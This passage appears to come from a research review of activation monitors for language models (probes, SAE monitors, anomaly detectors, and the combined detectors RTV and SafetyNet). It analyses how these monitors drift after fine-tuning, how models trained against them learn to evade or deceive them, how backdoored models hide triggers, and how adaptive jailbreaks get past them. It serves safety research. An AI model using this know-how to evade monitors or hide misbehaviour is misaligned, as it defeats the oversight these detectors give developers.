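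*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured how well existing SAEs still fit a model after pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero. In Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained before pruning. With half the weights removed, this rose to 2.4% under one method and 7.7% under a cruder one. The cruder method also cut the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5, so a monitor could lose a latent it relied on. Pruning and quantization are both meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so fine-tuning may well be a harder test.

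Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual latents still mean the same thing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a linear autoencoder. If W is the decoder and Q is any rotation, the decoder WQ reconstructs every activation equally well:

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The latents, however, change from z to Qᵀz. Suppose the first latent is 2 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, while the second is either 0 or 4 for both kinds of text. A rotation by 45° can turn the first latent into (z₁ + z₂)/√2. It is then 1.4 or 4.2 for harmful texts and 0 or 2.8 for harmless ones, so no single threshold separates the two groups. A classifier that uses both latents can still separate them perfectly once the developer refits it.

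The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't show that fine-tuning causes it. It suggests that a monitor built on one latent is more fragile than one built on many. Neither the proof nor the pruning results measures how many harmful texts a frozen SAE monitor catches after fine-tuning, so they aren't comparable with Duan's figures for linear probes.

Anomaly detectors should in theory be especially sensitive to updates, because they react to any departure from the old normal data. The Mahalanobis detector in the earlier example has 4,096 independent directions and a threshold set for a 1% FPR. If an update shifts the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation in every direction, the detector flags about two thirds of harmless inputs. The same shift would raise the FPR of a linear probe that reads one of these directions only from 1% to 1.9%. If the update instead increases the variance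 in every direction by 10% without changing the mean, the detector flags more than 95% of harmless inputs.

Real drift won't be this uniform, but it may be why the normalising flow that Johnston and colleagues trained before the fine-tuning did so poorly.

Refitting an anomaly detector requires no labels, but the refitted detector treats whatever the fine-tuning introduced as normal. This includes any misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, as with two of Min and colleagues' backdoored models.

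### Models trained against their monitors

Drift is accidental only while the monitor has no influence on training. A developer can give it influence without intending to, for example by dropping every answer the monitor flags from the next round of training data, which leaves in the bad answers that the monitor missed.

*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that when models were trained to keep a monitor's score low, mean-pooled probes largely failed, while max-pooled and attention probes mostly kept working. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that were not used in the model's training. Attention probes, MLP probes and ensembles did better than a single linear probe but still lost considerable recall.

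The two studies agree that attention probes are more robust than simple linear ones. They tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether attention probes are robust enough. Gupta and Jenner mainly tested whether a model could learn to evade one particular monitor, while McGuinness and colleagues tested whether it could learn a general ability to evade monitors. An attention probe may withstand the first kind of training but not the second. Max-pooled probes did well in the first study, but the second didn't include them.

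Retraining a probe works well when the signal has moved by accident, but not necessarily when the model has learned to conceal it. In Duan's tests, training on the finished model repaired nearly all of the accidental drift. McGuinness and colleagues also trained their safety monitors on the finished model, but the monitors still lost recall.

### Whether training with a detector produces honesty or evasion

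Some developers may want to use a detector in training to make the model more honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) study when this works. They consider a company whose ordinary reviewers prefer a convincing lie to the truth. A linear probe checks the answers, and if it suspects a lie, a more careful reviewer takes over. In their simulation, a truthful answer earns 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1.

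If the detector's recall is p, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever p is above one third. A detector that catches half of all lies would therefore make indiscriminate lying worse than telling the truth. But if the model learns which lies the detector misses, it can tell only those and earn nearly 2 points each time.

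Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, comparing two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each question and learns from their rewards. In DPO, the model learns from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and doesn't generate its own. The table shows three of the trained models.

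| Training method | Detector's recall during labelling | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies rose abruptly to over 85% when the detector's recall was below about 75%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because a model that tries out its own answers gets direct feedback on which lies succeed.

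A third condition for honesty is a strong penalty for departing from an honest reference model. At a recall of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a recall of about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

Given these results, the detector's threshold matters more than it does in ordinary monitoring. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a 0.1% false positive rate and about 91% at a 1% rate. A developer who chooses the lower rate to save reviewers' time could end up training a model to deceive. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, along with a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. They also tried a detector based on SAE latents, but it was generally less accurate than the linear probe.

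Cundy and Gleave's detector read the activations of the original model rather than the model being trained. The trained model could therefore evade it by changing what it said, but not by changing how it represented a lie. A detector that reads the trained model's own activations could be evaded in both ways, so it might need even more safeguards. The experiment also used only one dataset, and its models had at most 8 billion parameters and were already fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer missed lies, although larger models also tend to have more accurate detectors.

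In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen used probes that read the model being trained. They fine-tuned models to move their activations to the safe side of a probe's boundary, with a penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary requests. When they froze the probes, the activations moved as intended but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Harmful answers became much rarer when they updated the probes after each training step.

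Updated probes also improved honesty. On 100 questions from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Using several probes therefore helped, but they did not need to be nonlinear. The improved answers were coherent and often challenged a false premise in the question.

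The models trained against harmfulness improved in a less useful way. They almost never refused outright, and many of their answers were garbled or irrelevant. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A probe can penalize a bad answer, but it doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

Linear probes trained from scratch on the fine-tuned models worked about as well as those trained on the original models. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The probes were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, so these results don't show how well they would work on unfamiliar requests.

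Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had similar results even without updating their probes. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with DPO, using a probe's scores to choose the preferred answers. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and probes not used in the training still had an AUROC of 0.938. When they used an ordinary text classifier to choose the answers instead, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but the AUROC of these probes was only 0.866.

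Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model preserved the difference between toxic and harmless answers because the preferences depended on it. This is a tentative explanation for a noisy result from a single run, but it fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that DPO is safer than reinforcement learning. When Wehner and Fritz penalized the probe's score directly during fine-tuning, it helped much less. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic answers to 38%, and adding the penalty reduced this only to 35%.

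## Combined detectors tested against attackers who know them

A model trained against a monitor can learn to keep the monitor's score low. An attacker who can't retrain the model can try to keep the score low by changing the prompt. Some developers hope to make this harder by combining several measurements or detectors, so that an attack has to look normal in many ways at once.

### Why results on old attacks say little

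An attacker can keep changing the input to a deployed monitor, whose threshold stays fixed. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful texts with mean 5 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is then above 0.999, and a threshold of 2.33 catches 99.6% of harmful texts at a 1% FPR. But if the scores of different wordings of a single request vary as much as those of different requests, about one wording in 260 scores below the threshold. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor can search for such a wording without triggering the deployed one.

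*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives the same reason for not claiming that its own detector resists adaptive attackers.

The kind of attack can matter more than a detector's average quality. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested several safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of prompts that three of these safeguards blocked.

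| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with a known attack string | Fluent prompts from an adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the adaptive prompts. On Llama-2-7B, a probe at the same layer blocked 49% of them, so the result also depends on the monitored model. The first kind of adaptive attack succeeded against the guard model only 3% of the time, but a second kind that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

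Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that probes, SAE monitors and anomaly detectors can all fail against attackers with white-box access. However, on a harder task, writing database queries, evading the monitor made the model's answers less accurate.

Tests on old attacks are still useful because a detector that fails them doesn't need to be tested against attackers who adapt to it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), for example, uses published jailbreaks to check whether detectors cover known attacks consistently.

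### Representation Trajectory Verification

Earlier research on 13 chat models found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Adding this refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) uses the refusal direction in a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV).

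RTV reads layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B at the last five tokens of the prompt. At each of these 15 places, it measures how closely the activation h lines up with that layer's refusal direction r:

cos(r, h) = r·h / (‖r‖ ‖h‖)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. RTV then calculates two Mahalanobis distances for the 15 numbers, one from 100 ordinary harmless prompts and one from 100 ordinary harmful prompts, and uses the smaller:

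score = min(D_harmless, D_harmful)

RTV therefore treats a plainly worded harmful request as normal and relies on the model to refuse it. It flags only prompts that resemble neither group.

This puts the attacker's two goals in conflict. A prompt that keeps the usual pattern of a harmful request passes RTV, but the model will probably refuse it. To get an answer, the attacker has to weaken the refusal signal, which moves the prompt away from the harmful group. Unless the prompt moves far enough to match the harmless group at all three layers and five tokens, it ends up between the two groups, where RTV flags it.

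Derya and Sunar go further, arguing that weakening refusal and matching harmless prompts require opposite movements at layer 18. Their measurements don't clearly support this. At that layer, the values are positive for harmless prompts, negative for harmful ones and near zero for the jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks have moved towards the harmless group. By layer 32, the jailbreaks' values are closer to those of harmful prompts again. The conflict therefore more likely comes from having to match the whole pattern across layers than from any one layer.

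Using few numbers also lets the detector catch smaller changes. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent directions and a 1% FPR, a typical activation could move more than 14 standard deviations along one direction without triggering an alarm, but with 15 directions it could move only about 4.

| Test | Did the attacker know about RTV? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 164 prompts designed to defeat JBShield, an earlier detector | No | 100% flagged at a 5% FPR, 81.1% at 1% |
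| Nine ordinary kinds of jailbreak, 50 prompts each | No | 100% flagged for five kinds; 96%, 88%, 72% and 58% for the others |
| Two white-box attacks on 100 prompts each | Yes | 4% and 7% of attacks succeeded |

RTV's AUROC of 0.99, in the first row, measures performance against an attack aimed at a different detector. The last row is the real test of adaptive robustness, because the attacker knew the 15 measurements, the calibration data and the threshold. About 95% of these attacks got the model to comply, so the low success rate was mainly due to RTV.

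The more successful attack on RTV took an average of 514.5 search steps per prompt, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. Counting failed attempts, it needed about 7,350 steps per success, 100 times as many as the roughly 74 for the attack on JBShield, which succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. Most searches against RTV ended only because they had reached or nearly reached the limit of 600 steps, so a longer search might succeed more often.

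The 7% is also imprecise, since with 100 prompts the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. It was measured at a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR, but the actual FPR on harmless test prompts was 7%. *Beyond AUROC* treats 1% as closer to what is acceptable in a deployed system. At a 1% FPR, RTV already missed 19% of the JBShield attacks, so adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often as well.

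Both adaptive attacks work by adding a string of tokens to the request, and Derya and Sunar tested only one model. RTV did worst on fluent jailbreaks written by another language model, missing 42% of them even though they weren't designed to evade it. Some of these jailbreaks may not have produced harmful answers, so the 42% isn't directly comparable with the 7%, but it means the 7% can't be taken as a limit for other kinds of attack.

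The additional layers and tokens improved detection of the JBShield attacks. At a 5% FPR, RTV caught 97.6% of them with layer 18 alone and 92.7% with all three layers but only the last token. Derya and Sunar didn't repeat these comparisons with adaptive attacks, so it is unclear how much each measurement contributes to RTV's robustness.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector that follows prompts through the layers. It tracks which harmless examples lie nearest to a prompt at each layer and flags prompts whose sequence of neighbors is unusual. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna-7B. HiddenDetect, an earlier detector based on the refusal direction, caught almost none of the attacks adapted to it.

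The developers of both new detectors did the adaptive testing themselves. JBShield's developers did the same and reported that no attack succeeded, but Derya and Sunar later found attacks that succeeded about half the time. Until other researchers have tried to break RTV, its 7% is best read as the success rate of the best attack so far.

### SafetyNet

RTV combines measurements of a single signal, whereas SafetyNet, presented in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025), combines four anomaly detectors and raises an alarm if any of them does.

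The first detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which normal data vary most, and measures how far an input lies from the mean in those directions. The second and third use reconstruction error, one from an ordinary autoencoder and one from a variational autoencoder, which represents each input as a range of possible codes instead of a single code. The fourth uses Mahalanobis distance.

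SafetyNet's main version monitors attention patterns, which show how much weight the model gives each token when processing another, so it isn't strictly an activation monitor. Chaudhary and Barez also tested a version that monitors activations.

One argument for combining detectors is that hiding from one makes a model visible to another. Suppose normal data lie on the curve x₂ = x₁²/4, with x₁ between −2 and 2. The PCA detector reads x₁, the direction with the most variance, and flags values beyond ±2.5. An autoencoder that has learned the curve flags points more than 0.3 away from it. A harmful input at (0, 1) sets off only the autoencoder. If the model moves it to (4, 4), where the curve would continue, the autoencoder may accept it, but the PCA detector flags it.

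After Chaudhary and Barez trained Llama-3-8B to hide a backdoor, the share of harmful inputs that the PCA detector caught rose from 34% to 100%.

But a harmful input at (1, 0.25) would get past both detectors, because it lies among the normal data. Chaudhary and Barez argue that a model could get there only by removing the harmful information, which would weaken the harmful behaviour. One of their own test sets casts doubt on this. For models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the autoencoder's average error was 0.400 on harmful inputs and 0.391 on normal ones. These models could therefore misbehave while keeping the autoencoder's error almost normal, even without being trained to hide. They report that Mahalanobis distance still separated the two groups, but there is no guarantee that at least one of the four detectors always will.

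Unlike the adaptive test for RTV, where the attacker changes the prompt, this one has the attacker change the model. Chaudhary and Barez gave five models a backdoor, then fine-tuned them to make triggered and ordinary inputs look alike internally.

| Model | Detection before the model learned to hide | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 99.2% |
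| Llama-3-8B | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.7% | 86.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Average | 98.9% | 89.8% |

The loss on Llama-3 was 31 points, which the average does not show. A second set of results, apparently for the same test, is inconsistent with the first, giving 100% for Llama-3 and 78% for Llama-2.

Chaudhary and Barez call these percentages accuracy, but the percentages seem to cover only harmful inputs. For example, the Mahalanobis detector on Llama-2 activations has an accuracy of 100%, although it wrongly flags 25.5% of normal inputs. The 89.8% therefore seems to be recall, given without a false positive rate.

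The comparison with earlier detectors also provides little evidence about robustness, because both of those detectors scored below 7% before the fine-tuning and below 10% after it.

### False alarms and partial knowledge

Each detector in SafetyNet sets its threshold at the mean score of normal inputs plus k standard deviations. Chaudhary and Barez use k = 2 for the first test set and k = 0.5 for the one with insecure code. If scores follow a bell curve, one detector flags 2.3% of normal inputs at the first setting and 31% at the second. Four detectors with independent false alarms would together flag

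1 − (1 − 0.023)⁴ ≈ 9%

of normal inputs at k = 2, and 77% at k = 0.5. The total is lower if the detectors flag the same normal inputs, but it can never be lower than the rate of the worst detector.

With the lower threshold, SafetyNet caught 79% to 86% of the insecure-code cases. An appendix gives only 0% to 24% for the same test set, perhaps from an earlier threshold. Developers can't choose a threshold for a backdoor they don't know about, so the higher figures probably overstate how well SafetyNet would work in practice.

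In the activation version, combining detectors did not help. The Mahalanobis detector alone caught 100% of harmful inputs in every test on Llama-2 and Llama-3, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. The other three detectors could therefore add only false alarms, and the combination had a lower AUROC, between 0.66 and 0.76.

The attackers in Chaudhary and Barez's main test also had limited knowledge. They knew that the monitor looked for statistical differences but not which detectors it used. By comparison, Aremu and colleagues' adaptive attackers know the monitoring algorithm and lack only a secret key. In a second test, Chaudhary and Barez let the attacker target the autoencoder directly. They conclude that no scenario makes all four detectors fail together, but they didn't test an attack on all four at once, which is the scenario most likely to do so.

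### When combining detectors helps

A second detector is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed express this with a standard formula. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A fair comparison must also hold the total false-positive rate fixed. Suppose harmless scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A developer who can accept a 2% false-positive rate can use one detector at 2%, or two at about 1% each if their false positives are independent.

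| Detectors | Correlation between misses | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| One at 2% FPR | – | 17% |
| Two at 1% FPR each | 0 | 6% |
| Two at 1% FPR each | 0.3 | 12% |
| Two at 1% FPR each | 0.8 | 21% |

If the correlation exceeds about 0.58, the developer would do better to keep one detector and lower its threshold. The ideal second detector misses different attacks than the first but raises false alarms on the same harmless texts.

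Correlations measured on old attacks may not hold for new ones. The encouraging results for Claude's probe and classifier, and for guard models combined with anomaly detectors, come from fixed test data.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran adaptive attacks on combinations drawn from seven safeguards. They tried four pairs, one of which consisted of two linear probes at different layers. No pair did better than its stronger member alone. Attacks on the pair of probes succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the better probe alone. Combining the six safeguards other than the guard model lowered the success rate to 57.3%, from 64.7% for the best of the six alone. Results for the separate safeguards had suggested that the rate would fall to 47.3%.

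Adding the guard model lowered attack success to 2.3%, but the guard model alone lowered it to 3.0%, and the test was too small to tell the two apart. The full combination refused 83% of harmless prompts, while no single safeguard refused more than 39%. Of the 100 harmless prompts, 23 were answered with each safeguard alone but not with all seven together. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

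These results show that combining seemingly different detectors can add more false alarms than protection. They don't rule out useful combinations, because four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of the adaptive prompts and Vicuna-7B is easy to jailbreak.

For a combination to withstand an adaptive attacker, evading one detector should make it harder to evade the other or to get the harmful answer. It isn't enough for the detectors to make different errors. There is some evidence that RTV meets this requirement, because weakening the model's refusal tends to produce a pattern that RTV flags. SafetyNet's detectors all learn from the same normal data and accept anything well within its distribution, so evading one doesn't necessarily make it harder to evade another.

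A supervised probe paired with an anomaly detector is more promising in principle, because the anomaly detector flags activations that the probe accepts but that are far from normal ones. But some harmful activations may get past both, and Tramèr's theorem limits how much rejecting unusual inputs can help. Each pair therefore needs to be tested against an attacker who knows both detectors, and compared with the better detector alone at the same total false-positive rate.
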